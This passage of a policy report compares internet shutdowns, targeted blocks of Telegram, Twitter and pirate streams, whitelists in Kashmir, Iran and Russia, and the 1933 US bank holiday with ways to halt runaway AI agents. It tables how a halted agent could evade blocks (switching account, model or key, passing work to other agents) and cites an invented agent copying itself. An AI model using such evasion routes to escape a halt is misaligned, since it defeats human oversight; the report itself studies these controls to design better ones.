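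People fleeing also need to know where soldiers are and which roads are safe. In a 2022 statement carried by Scoop, Golda Benjamin of Access Now said that people in Myanmar could not get life-saving information as they fled. Displaced families may also need a network to spend money held in a phone account or consult a distant doctor. These dangers are plausible, but the statement gives no figures for missed warnings, failed payments or untreated patients.

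Access Now has collected personal accounts from all these conflicts. *15 stories from Tigray's internet siege* (Kim, Anthonio and Weldemichel, 2022) contains 15, and *Sound of the silenced* (Anthonio, Rosson and colleagues, 2026) contains eight from several countries. Such accounts can establish that a harm happened and how, but not how often, because a group campaigning against shutdowns chose them and the people cut off most completely are the hardest to interview.

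### From hours to months

Interruptions to emergency care can cause harm immediately, while routine care can wait longer. During the 2022 Rogers outage in Canada, people couldn't make emergency calls from the first hour, and a doctor treating a heart attack can't wait a day for a specialist. *The Impact of General Strike on Government Healthcare Delivery in Kerala State* compared hospital visits in the Indian state on strike days with those on the days around them. Outpatient visits fell, but emergency visits did not fall significantly at six of the seven centers with emergency data. Patients did not make up the missed outpatient visits the next day. Phones still work during a strike, so the study only indicates what care people put off when they can't easily travel.

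Over days and weeks, people find substitutes. In Kashmir, the J&K Bank placed newspaper notices to reach its customers, and someone had to carry the text to the newspaper office on a memory stick. JKCCS found that drivers took messages between branches and that the bank ran extra offices in Delhi and Mumbai until the end of October. When phone service returned, Save Heart Kashmir posted its specialists' numbers on hospital walls. These substitutes were slow and often expensive. A saffron trader drove out of the region to file a tax return online, which took him three days.

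Defaults on loan installments at the J&K Bank also rose, from 125 before August 5 to 11,578 in September. Closed shops must have caused many of these, but customers had also lost online banking.

When a shutdown lasts for months, some losses remain after the connection returns. YSS Microtech, a Kashmiri software firm, was out of touch with its 400 clients for almost four months. It lost 150 of them and shrank from 12 employees to five. An association for the families of people who had disappeared lost contact with those it helped, and couldn't reach many of them when mobile service resumed because their numbers had changed.

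### Shutdowns without an end date

More shutdowns now last long enough to do this kind of damage. At the end of 2025, 75 were still in effect in 33 countries, up from 54 in 26 countries a year earlier, according to Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*. *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, October 2026) warned that indefinite shutdowns were increasing every year. It draws on anonymous testimony from 2024 to 2026, including from Myanmar, Sudan, Gaza and the island of Annobón in Equatorial Guinea, according to CircleID's *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns Across Conflict Regions*.

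Access Now also argues that service may not return when a government announces the end of a shutdown. Equipment may be damaged, or the connection may be slow or limited to some areas. In *Ethiopie : nouvelles perturbations de l'internet au Tigré*, Poireault (2026) reported that Tigray had new internet disruptions in September 2026.

The government said it had restored the internet in 80 Kashmir hospitals from January 1, 2020, but staff told The Wire that only hospital heads and selected senior officials could get online. An official at one medical college said no ward had access. Whoever ends a halt should therefore check with the people who do the work, such as ward doctors, because their managers may be the only ones back online.

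### Four functions to check before a halt

These cases suggest asking about four functions before stopping any widely used service:

- **Emergency calls.** Can people still call for help, and can an ambulance reach them? Officials in Kashmir said they couldn't put about 120 new ambulances into service because they needed the internet to track them.
- **Medicine supply.** How many days of stock do hospitals and pharmacies have, and can they reorder without the service?
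- **Wages and benefits.** When is the next payday, and can people withdraw money they already have? Can hospitals still get insurance approvals?
- **Warnings.** How will people hear about a storm or an attack? Fruit growers in Kashmir normally got weather updates over WhatsApp. Heavy snow in the winter of 2019 permanently damaged their trees, and JKCCS attributes the losses partly to the missing updates.

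The AI cases so far don't show that agents perform any of these functions. Agents buy ordinary goods in small numbers, and the agents that the June 2026 withdrawal is known to have disrupted were mostly writing software. Buying a water filter is similar to reordering medicine, but an agent's purchase of a filter doesn't show that a hospital relies on agents to reorder its medicine. The person preparing a halt would have to ask ambulance services, hospitals, employers and weather agencies which agents they use, if any.

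How long a halt can safely last could depend on how often the agent acts. If an agent reorders a hospital's medicine once a week, a two-hour halt would probably do no harm, but during a ten-day halt the hospital could run out of some medicines unless someone notices and places the order by hand. This is an inference from Kashmir's supply problems.

A halt at a model provider would also affect people who don't use agents. A doctor who checks symptoms with a chatbot would lose that tool, much as the junior doctor in Srinagar lost access to the medical website he used. But if phones and the rest of the internet still worked, the doctor who lost the chatbot could search the web or phone a colleague, so the harm should be much smaller than in Kashmir.

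## Blocking only the intended target

A halt that stopped only the harmful activity would not affect hospitals, shops or anyone else. Governments and courts have often tried to do this on the internet by blocking a single app or website. Blocking equipment checks traffic for a label, such as an address or a name, and stops everything that carries it. Other services with the same label are therefore blocked too, and the target may be able to get around the block by changing its label.

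### Telegram in Russia, 2018

A Russian court banned the messaging app Telegram after it refused to give the security services access to its users' encrypted messages. The state media regulator, Roskomnadzor, began enforcing the ban on April 16, 2018. At first it told internet providers to block only Telegram's own IP addresses, the numbers networks use to deliver data, according to Meduza (2018). Telegram got around this by using addresses in Amazon's cloud. Roskomnadzor then blocked hundreds of thousands of Amazon's addresses and more than a million of Google's. The total number of blocked addresses was almost 16 million by April 17 and almost 18 million by April 26, according to The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018).

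The Moscow Times (2018) reported that Alexander Zharov, who ran the regulator, called this a "battle between munitions and armor", in which his staff found and blocked the addresses Telegram was moving to. He also admitted that some of the blocked networks contained more than half a million addresses used by unrelated, law-abiding companies.

The blocks disrupted hundreds of other online services. Human Rights Watch's *Russia's Internet War and its Collateral Damage* (2018) describes a Moscow family who found Amazon's shop, Google Search and an airline's check-in page all down in one weekend. Meduza's *The damage done* (2018) lists dozens of services that failed unpredictably, including movie tickets one day and dental scans the next. Viber, a competitor of Telegram, had trouble connecting calls. Roskomnadzor denied responsibility. Some of these outages may have had other causes, but it is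 unlikely that so many unrelated services failed in the same two weeks by chance.

Fortune (2018) quoted Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, as saying that the app still worked for most people in Russia. He had an obvious reason to say so, but Meduza also found that many users could still reach it. Durov offered to pay people who ran proxy servers, which pass traffic along from a different address. Telegram had prepared to keep changing addresses, but a dentist's software supplier had no reason to expect a block.

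### Twitter in Russia, 2021

In March 2021, Roskomnadzor slowed traffic to Twitter, without cutting it off, to pressure the company to remove posts. Its new equipment identified traffic more narrowly, by the website's name instead of its IP address. Browsers usually send this name unencrypted when they open a secure connection. Twitter uses the name t.co for shortened links, and the first rule matched any name containing those four characters, so it also slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com (Foreign Policy, 2021).

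Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2021), in *Throttling Twitter*, worked out how the equipment behaved. They had eight test connections inside Russia, seven of which slowed Twitter. On the eighth, they recorded the download of a 383-kilobyte image from Twitter, then replayed the recording between their Russian connections and a server at their university. The replay never contacted Twitter, so something in the traffic had to trigger any slowdown. As a control, they replayed the recording with every bit inverted, so it contained no readable name.

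The original recording slowed to between 130 and 150 kilobits per second, a speed at which the image takes 20 to 24 seconds to load. The researchers scrambled different parts of the opening message and found that the equipment was checking the field with the site's name. They then tried the names of 100,000 popular websites and found that the equipment slowed only t.co and twitter.com.

Roskomnadzor corrected the t.co rule more than 24 hours after the throttling began. Xue and colleagues got access to their test connections only after the correction, so the evidence about Microsoft and Reddit comes from users' reports on the first day. Until April 2, a similar rule slowed any domain name ending in "twitter.com", including unrelated ones such as throttletwitter.com.

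Even the corrected rule had side effects. Roskomnadzor said it was slowing only pictures, audio and video, but it also slowed a Twitter address that supplies code the site needs to work. The internet provider OBIT had outages and reportedly had to remove the throttling equipment from its network to restore service.

Users could get around the throttling with a VPN, or by splitting the opening message so that the equipment couldn't read the name. But Twitter eventually removed 91% of the content Roskomnadzor had listed, and on May 17 the regulator stopped the throttling on landlines. One likely reason this worked better than the Telegram block is that an app can change its address without its users noticing, while a website can't easily give up the name its visitors know.

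### Football piracy in Spain, 2025 and 2026

A court order from December 2024 requires internet providers to block addresses during matches if LaLiga, Spain's top football league, links them to pirate streams. The league can add new addresses based on its own assessment, according to Van der Sar in *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order*. The blocks began in February 2025 and resumed with the new season in September 2026, according to Camiña (2026) in *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*.

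Some of the blocked addresses belong to Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between websites and their visitors and serves many sites from each address. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* measured the effect of the blocking from January to June 2026. OONI is a nonprofit whose volunteers run an app that tests whether they can reach websites. OONI usually counted an address as blocked if, within the same hour, more than 90% of attempts to reach it from a Spanish network failed and almost all attempts from Germany succeeded. It then checked which of 9.2 million website names led to the blocked addresses.

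The blocks affected 554,507 of these names at some point, or about 6%. On many match days, blocking 4 to 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 names in a single hour. The damage depended mostly on how many sites shared each address.

| Company | Blocked addresses | Affected names | Names per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare (main network) | 2,218 | 501,305 | 226 |
| Amazon (main network) | 4,286 | 11,647 | 2.7 |
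| Squarespace | 1 | 18,592 | 18,592 |

These figures don't count people harmed. OONI included a site whether or not anyone in Spain tried to visit it, and its list includes the Australian Senate's site as well as the pirate sites. OONI could also have missed blocked addresses that its volunteers didn't test. Van der Sar reports in *Spain’s Constitutional Court Won’t Hear Challenge to LaLiga’s Piracy IP Blocks* that Cloudflare partly sponsored the research and that LaLiga questions the method.

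On a Saturday night in November 2026, the customer support forum of Movistar, a Spanish internet provider, became unreachable. People trying to reach it through another provider saw a notice citing the court order that LaLiga had obtained together with a company owned by Telefónica, which also owns Movistar. Neither LaLiga nor Movistar has confirmed the cause, but the outage is hard to reconcile with LaLiga's claim that its system is "focused, precise, and without collateral impact on legitimate services". By Sunday the forum had moved from Cloudflare to an Amazon service, which a pirate site could have done just as easily.

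Websites commonly share IP addresses. *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, by Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, reports that fewer than 0.2% of the names ending in .com, .net or .org have an IPv4 address, the older and still common kind, to themselves. The paper also describes a similar case in Austria, where in 2022 a block on a few Cloudflare addresses cut people off from thousands of unrelated websites. One of the researchers works for Cloudflare and another used to.

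### Five ways to label an agent

The best label for a block would be one that only the target has and that it can't operate without. Someone who wants to stop a runaway AI agent could choose among at least five labels. The comparison below is an inference from how agents run, since no one has tested these blocks against each other.

| Label | Who else has it | How the agent could get around the block |
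|---|---|---|
| Network address | People and agents on the same office network, cloud or gateway | Run on another server or use a proxy |
| Customer account | The customer's other agents, or all of a reseller's customers | Use a second account |
| Model version | Everyone who uses that model | Switch to another model |
| Credential, such as a password or key | Every person or agent that uses it | Use another key |
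| Agent identifier | Nobody, if each running copy has its own | Register again or pass the work to another agent |

Blocking an agent by its network address would repeat the Telegram problem. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) argues against tying an agent's identity to an address, because several agents may share one device and one agent may use several devices and connections at once. Users share addresses, just as websites do. Habib and colleagues found that 5% of users' addresses sent 55% of the web requests they studied. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) found that this kind of sharing is increasing.

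A model version is the bluntest of the five labels, and in June 2026 Anthropic had no way to narrow it by nationality.

Revoking credentials is less precise than it looks, because many organizations share them among agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared keys, and only 21.9% give agents identities of their own. If a company's ordering agent and its payroll agent use the same key, revoking it to stop one would also stop the other. Other agents use a person's login. If the café owner's agent logs in to the supplier's website with the owner's password, the supplier can't block that password without locking out the owner.

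### Giving each agent its own identifier

Giving each agent its own identifier could solve much of this problem. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes partial identifiers, which pick out a group of agents, from unique identifiers, which software can generate cryptographically without a central registry. A model version is a partial identifier.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes a fuller record that would list the particular running agent, its operator, the person or process that authorized it, its tools, what it may do and for how long. A service with that record could block one running copy of the café's agent, every agent from the same operator, or only the agents that can make payments.

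But agents are easy to copy. Otsuka and colleagues point out that someone who copies an agent can copy its key too, and the key then can't be used to tell the copies apart. One remedy is to issue a short-lived certificate to each running program after checking which program it is and where it runs. The payments company Block already uses such a system. These checks cover only the program, so an agent with a valid certificate can still do harm a moment later if someone feeds it malicious instructions.

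It may also be unclear what counts as one agent. In an invented example from *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a homeowner's agent makes 17 copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, and the copies consult agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the police ask about unauthorized access to a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one was responsible.

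Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an agent's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which tells the agents themselves apart and picks out units with stable goals. Thin identification might be enough for an emergency halt, because a service could stop everything belonging to one owner. That would also stop the owner's harmless agents, but it wouldn't affect other owners' agents.

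None of this is standard yet. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists traceable identity among its ten principles for managing agents, but cautions that the practices behind the principles vary widely in maturity.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

An identifier makes it possible to stop a particular agent, but someone still has to decide which agents to stop. With many agents, that probably means using a detector, software that looks for suspicious behavior. In a made-up example, 1,000,000 agents use a service and 500 of them are harmful. The detector catches 95% of the harmful agents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

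| | Harmful agents | Harmless agents |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 | 999,500 |
| Stopped | 475 | 9,995 |
| Still running | 25 | 989,505 |

The detector stops 10,470 agents, and only 4.5% of them are harmful. It stops about 21 harmless agents for each harmful one.

This happens because harmful agents are rare. If 50,000 of the million agents were harmful, the same detector would stop 47,500 harmful agents and 9,500 harmless ones, so 83% of the agents it stopped would be harmful. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless agents, that figure would be about 99%. Anyone choosing a detector should therefore ask how it performs when almost every agent is harmless.

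Even this poor detector does far less damage than a blanket halt, which would stop all 999,500 harmless agents, 100 times as many as the detector would. The blanket halt would also stop the 25 harmful agents that the detector missed, but it would stop about 39,600 more harmless agents for each of them. This could make sense only if those few agents might do enormous damage, for example by copying themselves.

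The calculation assumes that the service can stop each agent separately. If it had to revoke keys that each served ten agents, it could stop as many as 104,700 agents. The calculation also treats all agents as equally important. A detector that looks for sudden bursts of orders would be more likely to flag a wholesaler's busy agent than a café's. If the harmless agents it flagged did 20 times as much work as the average agent, stopping 1% of the agents would stop about 20% of the work.

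### Appeals and quick release

The length of the halt matters as much as the number of harmless agents halted. If all 9,995 harmless agents are off for a day, they lose a total of 239,880 hours of operation. If the service clears 9,000 of them after an hour and the other 995 after a day, they lose 32,880 hours, or 86% less, with the same detector.

If each review took ten minutes, clearing all 10,470 cases by hand within an hour would take 1,745 reviewers. A second automatic check could handle most of the cases instead. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, only about 100 harmless agents would stay halted, but it would also release about 24 harmful ones. If both checks looked for the same bursts of orders, the second would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

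Appeals also depend on people knowing that something has been blocked and why. When the Movistar forum went down, customers of the provider DIGI saw a notice naming the court order, but Telefónica's customers got no response. After a website owner complained about a block, Vodafone told him there was "no effective, guaranteed or mandatory mechanism" to prevent collateral damage or to tell users the real reason, according to Insider Sport (2026). LaLiga had told him to contact Cloudflare.

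LaLiga has a mailbox for complaints, and in 2025 it said it had received no formal ones. That is weak evidence that the blocks did no harm, since people who don't know why a site has failed are unlikely to complain to LaLiga.

OONI found that most Spanish providers lifted the blocks soon after each match, so sites usually came back that night without an appeal. But the same address can be blocked again the next weekend. *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante* (Bustos, 2026) reports that Olivier Maras, a consultant in the town of Pego, had lost access to his business for 115 hours by October 2026. For AI agents, a successful appeal should therefore also correct the rule or record that caused the mistake. Otherwise, the detector may flag the same agent again an hour later.

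How a service stops an agent affects how easily it can reverse the decision. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revoking an agent's active session from permanently removing its identity and permissions everywhere. It warns that an agent may remain registered, and other services may still trust it, after its session ends, which is dangerous if the agent is harmful. But when about 95% of the agents stopped are harmless, it makes sense to revoke sessions first and remove identities only after a review.

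## Keeping essential services open during a shutdown

The blocks on Telegram, Twitter and pirate streams were based on blocklists, which specify what should stop. With an exemption list, often called a whitelist, everything stops except what is on the list. If officials forget to include a pharmacy, it goes offline, whereas a harmful site missing from a blocklist stays up.

### Exempt sites, exempt users and domestic networks

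An internet provider can keep chosen sites open during a shutdown by blocking all requests except those to a list of permitted names or addresses. It can also exempt particular users by their SIM card or network address. A country can also build a domestic network by running banks, messaging apps and government sites on servers inside its borders, so that they can stay connected to each other when the government cuts the foreign links.

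Iran used all of these methods in 2026. Almost all its foreign traffic passes through a gateway run by the state's Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. Networks constantly announce which addresses they can deliver to. According to *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026), Iran withdrew many of these announcements in its 2019 shutdown, but in 2026 it left them in place and the gateway silently discarded the traffic. Iran therefore still looked connected to anyone who checked only the announcements. Traffic between two computers inside Iran doesn't need the gateway, so domestic services could continue.

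Russia's shutdowns affect only mobile internet. They have occurred all over the country since May 2025, about 2,000 times a month according to Carnegie Politika (2025). The official reason is that Ukrainian drones use cell towers to navigate. During a shutdown, phones can reach only a list of approved services.

### Kashmir's 301 websites

On January 10, 2020, after Kashmir had been offline for five months, India's Supreme Court told the government to review the shutdown and restore essential services. The regional Home Department published a list of 153 permitted sites and services, which grew to 301 by January 24. The department told internet providers to install firewalls that allowed government sites, online banking and other essential services but blocked social media, The Wire reported.

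Lakshané and Waghre (2020), in *Analysis of URLs Whitelisted in Jammu and Kashmir*, tested the whitelist by setting a browser to block every address not on it. After removing duplicates, errors and entries without a web address, they had 270 sites to visit.

| Type of site | Usable | Partly usable | Not usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Education | 7 | 14 | 25 |
| News | 19 | 17 | 18 |
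| Travel | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Email | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All 270 sites, including other types | 58 | 68 | 144 |

Permitted sites usually failed because they needed something from an address that wasn't on the list. The median web page on a phone makes about 70 requests, many of them to other companies' servers for images, layout or functions such as search. The list included ICICI Bank's home page but not the address where customers log in. It included hdfc.com, but HDFC Bank's customers log in at hdfcbank.com. The regional public works department's site worked normally because it needed nothing from other addresses.

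Residents probably had a worse experience than the test suggests, because Lakshané and Waghre used a fast connection and didn't try to log in or pay for anything. People in Kashmir relied on slow 2G phone connections or kiosks in government offices. Waghre calculated that a fairly large page that loads in three seconds on 4G would take nearly three minutes on 2G.

### Iran's domestic network and privileged users

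When Iran cut itself off in January 2026, it at first also took down much of the domestic network, along with landlines and privileged SIM cards (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, 2026). The cut that began on February 28 was more selective. The digital rights group Filterwatch found that domestic services had few disruptions in the first week, although foreign traffic fell by more than 98%. News agencies published a list of sites that people could still use, including maps, translators, video, government portals and four domestic messaging apps (Filterwatch, *Wartime Digital Isolation*, 2026).

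By late April, Google Search and Google Images also worked on the domestic network, but they led only to content available inside Iran. Google Maps did not work. IODA, a project that monitors internet outages, inferred this from usage data for Google's products in *From War to Sovereignty* (2026).

Some apparent exemptions weren't real. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that internet scans detected seven times as many Iranian machines in mid-May as in early April, but almost all the increase came from false replies generated by equipment at the gateway. Some other machines were reachable only because their traffic never passed through the gateway. A reply from a machine doesn't prove that anyone can use the service, so a better test is to complete a real task, such as a payment.

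A few people kept access to the global internet, some through privileged "white" SIM cards and others by buying Internet Pro. A mobile operator began selling Internet Pro in February after businesses complained about the January cut, CNN reported. Iran's top security body approved it as a temporary scheme for businesses, according to Reuters' *Iran eases internet curbs for businesses as blackout enters third month* (2026). Holders of commercial cards got it first, then larger trade and industry organizations, while small producers had to wait, according to Iran International. Even buyers didn't get the whole internet. In April, three customers of one operator could use WhatsApp but not Telegram, according to Filterwatch's *From the Open Internet to Internet Sovereignty* (2026).

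The domestic network also depended on services abroad. Browsers use a website's security certificate to confirm they have reached the real site, and the certificate expires unless the owner renews it. More than 35 days into the shutdown, a user of the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt wrote in *Iran's internet outage and challenges for renewing letsencrypt certs* that servers in Iran couldn't contact the issuer to renew their certificates. An exempted site could therefore work for weeks and then fail when its certificate expired, even though it was still exempt.

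Software developers had a similar problem. Dalir's *From 80 Days Around the World to 80 Days in the Dark*, a strongly partisan account based on the experiences of friends and former colleagues, describes how programs on people's own computers failed because they fetched components from abroad. Iran had its own copies of these components, but they were slow and months out of date. Developers also lost their AI assistants and could run an AI model only if they had downloaded it before the shutdown.

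### Russia's changing lists

In August 2025, Russia's Digital Development Ministry agreed with telecom operators on a system for keeping essential services online during shutdowns. The ministry promised to keep marketplaces, deliveries and taxi apps available, as well as the automated connections that cash machines need, according to Meduza's *Russia prepares ‘white list’ of essential services to keep online* (2025). The list it published that September also included government services, the Mir payment system and the state-backed messenger MAX, but not WhatsApp, according to Reuters' *Russia lists local apps that will survive its internet blackouts* (2025). The news site www1.ru reported that only one bank was on the list.

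Russia's Digital Ministry based its white list on a ranking of the country's most popular sites and planned to update it weekly, according to Interfax's *Russia's Digital Ministry to weekly update list of sites* (2025). Popularity is a poor measure of need, since a company that delivers oxygen to patients at home might have few visitors to its site. Additions in April 2026 included a supermarket chain and a volunteer group that searches for missing people, but also the channel of the propagandist Vladimir Solovyov, according to Meduza's *Russia adds propagandist Vladimir Solovyov’s channel to ‘white list’* (2026).

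Being on the list did not guarantee access. Nine months after the first list, Putin ordered the government and the FSB security service to keep health platforms, government services and electronic payments available during cuts, according to *Putin Orders FSB and Government to Make ‘Critical Services’ Available* (The Moscow Times, 2026). Yet in a test in late July, Sberbank, the country's largest bank, wouldn't load on any of the four main mobile networks. *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026) reports the test without giving a cause. By then there was no single public list. The permitted services varied by operator and region and generally had to run on servers inside Russia.

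Aris also cites an analysis of about a billion mobile sessions, which found that only 30.5% of sessions in central Russia in July were unrestricted. In three regions bordering Ukraine, about 12% were.

### Who was left out

Iran's exemptions helped registered companies most. The German broadcaster DW reported that the groups eligible for Internet Pro did not include students or women who supported their families by selling online. In DW's *In Iran, internet access becomes a luxury for the few* (2026), a researcher said that many women in small towns had lost the income they made from selling dried fruit or handmade clothes online. An initial package cost about $11, a lot of money in Iran.

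Domestic apps were a poor substitute for some sellers. One told Iran International that eight years of work on an Instagram page had come to a halt. Another said a domestic platform had taken a large fee and then refused to advertise underwear.

People without privileged access could try the black market. For *The price of access*, Payande (2026) interviewed ten business owners, technicians and ordinary users in Iran. The price of a gigabyte of data through tools for getting around the block rose from about 100,000 rials before the war to between 4 million and 7 million during it. Ten interviews can't establish a national average, but they show why a small seller might have been unable to stay in business even with a way around the block.

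### Do exemptions make shutdowns longer?

Exemptions spare people harm. In April, for instance, Iran's schools were teaching online over the domestic network. Nobody has measured how much harm the exemptions prevented.

The main argument against exemptions is that they make shutdowns easier to sustain. *From Blackout to Whitelist* (2026), by the digital rights group ASL19, says that Internet Pro let the Iranian authorities prolong the cut without paralyzing the economy. In January, Chatham House's *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026) had warned that unequal access might let the government deny service to citizens for longer.

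Iran's experience is consistent with the idea that exempting essential services helps governments prolong shutdowns. Its January shutdown, which also cut domestic services, lasted nearly 20 days, while a later one that spared them lasted 88. But the later shutdown began with a war, which gave the authorities another reason to continue it. Governments can also sustain long shutdowns without a sophisticated exemption system. Libya's lasted nearly six months in 2011, according to the network analysis company Kentik, and Tigray's lasted more than two years.

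There is better evidence that exemptions change who has a reason to complain. Iranian businesses objected to the January shutdown, and an operator then sold some of them access during the next one. Those firms had less reason to press for everyone's access. In Kashmir, by contrast, the list of permitted sites followed a court ruling and was a step toward reopening, though fast mobile internet took another year to return.

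Privileged access can also turn people against a shutdown. In a national survey, 78% of Iranians called internet access unfair and fewer than 9% supported the restrictions, according to Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026). An aide to the president published these results to defend the government's decision to reconnect, so he had a motive to select favorable ones. Internet Pro appears to have continued after the reopening.

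Exemptions for ambulances and hospitals are worth the risk of a longer shutdown, because people can die within hours if these services stop. Exempting a business just because it is large or popular is harder to justify, since competitors with less influence would still face the shutdown.

### Certifying an essential agent

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for an agent economy, the last of which pauses all non-essential agent activity, but they don't define "essential". The network cases suggest how to define it, although applying them to AI agents is an inference.

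The company that sells access shouldn't decide who is essential. In Iran, customers applied to telecom operators, and the regulator later said some operators had broken the scheme's rules. For a hospital's agent, a health authority could make the decision, and the model, cloud and payment providers could carry it out. The authority should certify a task, such as ordering medicine, rather than everything the hospital does. It could also certify a class of tasks at once, such as orders from licensed pharmacies to licensed wholesalers, so that small pharmacies don't wait behind large hospital groups.

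The certificate has to cover every service the task needs, or the agent will fail as the banks on Kashmir's list did. The best way to find these services is to block everything the certificate doesn't cover and have the agent try to complete a real order. Exempting the agent's account at the model provider works only if the provider can refuse other accounts while keeping its servers running. A model stored on the hospital's own computers could be a backup, like the models that Iranian developers had downloaded. But if that model was causing the runaway activity, a halt at the provider wouldn't stop the hospital's copy.

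Checking applicants' identities won't prevent abuse. Internet Pro required a business license and matched the buyer's national ID to the owner of the SIM card. Even so, according to IranWire, Iran's judiciary chief said there were reports of people selling access to ineligible buyers for tens of millions of tomans. Dalir describes privileged users reselling their connections to neighbors by the gigabyte. Similarly, an exempt agent could place orders for agents that the halt had stopped. The services it uses therefore need to limit what it can buy, how much and from whom, and a person should check some of its orders.

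A telecom executive in Russia has proposed giving full mobile access to subscribers whom an operator can confidently identify as human rather than drone software. Such a rule would help people but could cut off a harmless AI agent ordering medicine.

Finally, the exemption should end when the halt does. Ending it earlier could leave a hospital without supplies, and ending it later could turn it into a lasting privilege. Internet Pro was supposed to be temporary, and Aris describes Russia's lists as an emergency measure that became permanent. The certificate behind the exemption should also lapse if the hospital changes the agent's model, tools or suppliers, since the earlier test would not cover the changes.

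### A hospital supply agent

In this invented example, a hospital's agent orders everything from intravenous fluids to printer paper. The health authority first asks whether staff could do the urgent ordering themselves. Two pharmacists can order 25 medicines a day by phone.

| Length of halt | Medicines to reorder | Pharmacists can order | Left for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 60 | 75 | 0 |
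| 5 days | 150 | 125 | 25 |
| 10 days | 400 | 250 | 150 |

The agent isn't essential in a three-day halt, but in a ten-day halt it is essential for ordering medicines, though not printer paper. The authority certifies it for medicine orders in halts expected to last more than three days.

Next, the hospital's technicians block everything except the agent's cloud server, its account at the model provider and the wholesaler's website. The test order fails because a separate company handles the wholesaler's logins. Once the technicians allow that company too, the order goes through. They also check when the security certificates expire, because a one-hour test wouldn't reveal one that runs out on the sixth day.

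The hospital has 30 days to pay for each order, so the agent doesn't need to make payments during the halt. Finance staff can pay older invoices by hand if the halt covers only agents' payments. If the halt stops all bank transfers, the hospital's payments to the wholesaler need an exemption too, or the wholesaler may stop delivering.

The wholesaler fills this agent's orders only if they are for medicines and are no more than 20% above the hospital's usual quantities. The agent has its own key, which the hospital's other agents can't use, and a pharmacist checks ten of its orders each day. If someone tricks the agent into ordering 50 times the normal amount of a sedative, the wholesaler refuses the order.

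This assumes that the agent's model is safe to keep running. If the halt was ordered because that model is behaving dangerously, the hospital shouldn't get an exemption for it. The hospital would need a different model that it has already tested with the agent, or enough extra staff to order the remaining 150 medicines by phone. Over ten days that is 15 more orders a day, which two more pharmacists could handle.

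## Setting a fixed-term pause: bank holidays and stock exchange closures

The hospital in that example could get through a three-day halt by phone but not a ten-day one, so it needs to know how long a halt will last. Finance has the longest record of blanket halts with a planned end. Governments have declared bank holidays, closing every bank in the country, and stock exchanges have suspended all trading, usually to stop a rush to withdraw money or sell shares. Some of these pauses ended the rush, while others only delayed it or made it worse.

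### The US bank holiday of March 1933

A bank lends out most of the money people deposit, so it can't repay everyone at once. If depositors fear that it will fail, they hurry to withdraw before others do, and this run can break even a sound bank. In early 1933, after three years of bank failures, Americans ran on banks across the country. The cash they held rose by $1.78 billion, or more than 30%, in the four weeks to March 8, according to the economist William Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*

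By the time Franklin Roosevelt became president on March 4, every state had closed its banks or restricted withdrawals. At 1 a.m. on March 6, he ordered all banks to stop doing business for four days. In earlier panics banks had refused to turn deposits into cash, but this was the first time anyone had stopped the entire US payments system. On March 9, Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, and Roosevelt extended the closure beyond the original four days.

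Officials meanwhile sorted the banks into three classes, according to Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933*. Class A banks were sound. Class B banks were weak or insolvent but might reopen after reorganization, and Class C banks would stay shut. On Monday, March 13, approved banks reopened in the 12 cities that had a Federal Reserve Bank, a regional branch of the US central bank. Banks in about 250 other cities followed on Tuesday, and banks in smaller places began reopening on Wednesday.

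On the Sunday evening before the first banks reopened, Roosevelt explained the plan on the radio and told listeners that their money would be safer in a reopened bank than under the mattress. The next day people lined up to put cash back. By the end of March they had returned $1.18 billion, two-thirds of what they had taken out. The New York Stock Exchange, which had also closed, reopened on March 15, and the Dow Jones index rose 15.34% that day. According to *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023), about 11,000 of the country's more than 18,000 banks reopened within three weeks, and another 3,000 over the next three months.

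### A week without cash, or several months

During the holiday, people could spend only the cash they already had. Workers struggled to cash their paychecks, though many shops sold household necessities on credit. Jabaily recounts that Boston street peddlers refused large bills, and that 28 people in a Bronx traffic court spent a day in jail rather than pay fines of $2 to $5 in cash.

Shops and towns also issued scrip, a temporary substitute for money. At a hotel near Los Angeles, wealthy guests used the hotel's own scrip for tips and haircuts, according to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past. Scrip was most common in small towns and rural areas, where banks stayed shut longer, according to the American Numismatic Association.

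For some people the pause lasted much longer than a week. In Massachusetts, some banks reopened under a rule that at first limited withdrawals to $10, for food, fuel and medicine. Dighe reports in *Saving Private Capitalism* that many small communities had no bank for months. On April 12, 4,215 banks holding nearly $4 billion in deposits were still closed. Jabaily's figure of some 4,000 banks that never reopened is probably too high, since a similar total from Jaremski and colleagues includes banks that reopened after raising substantial new capital.

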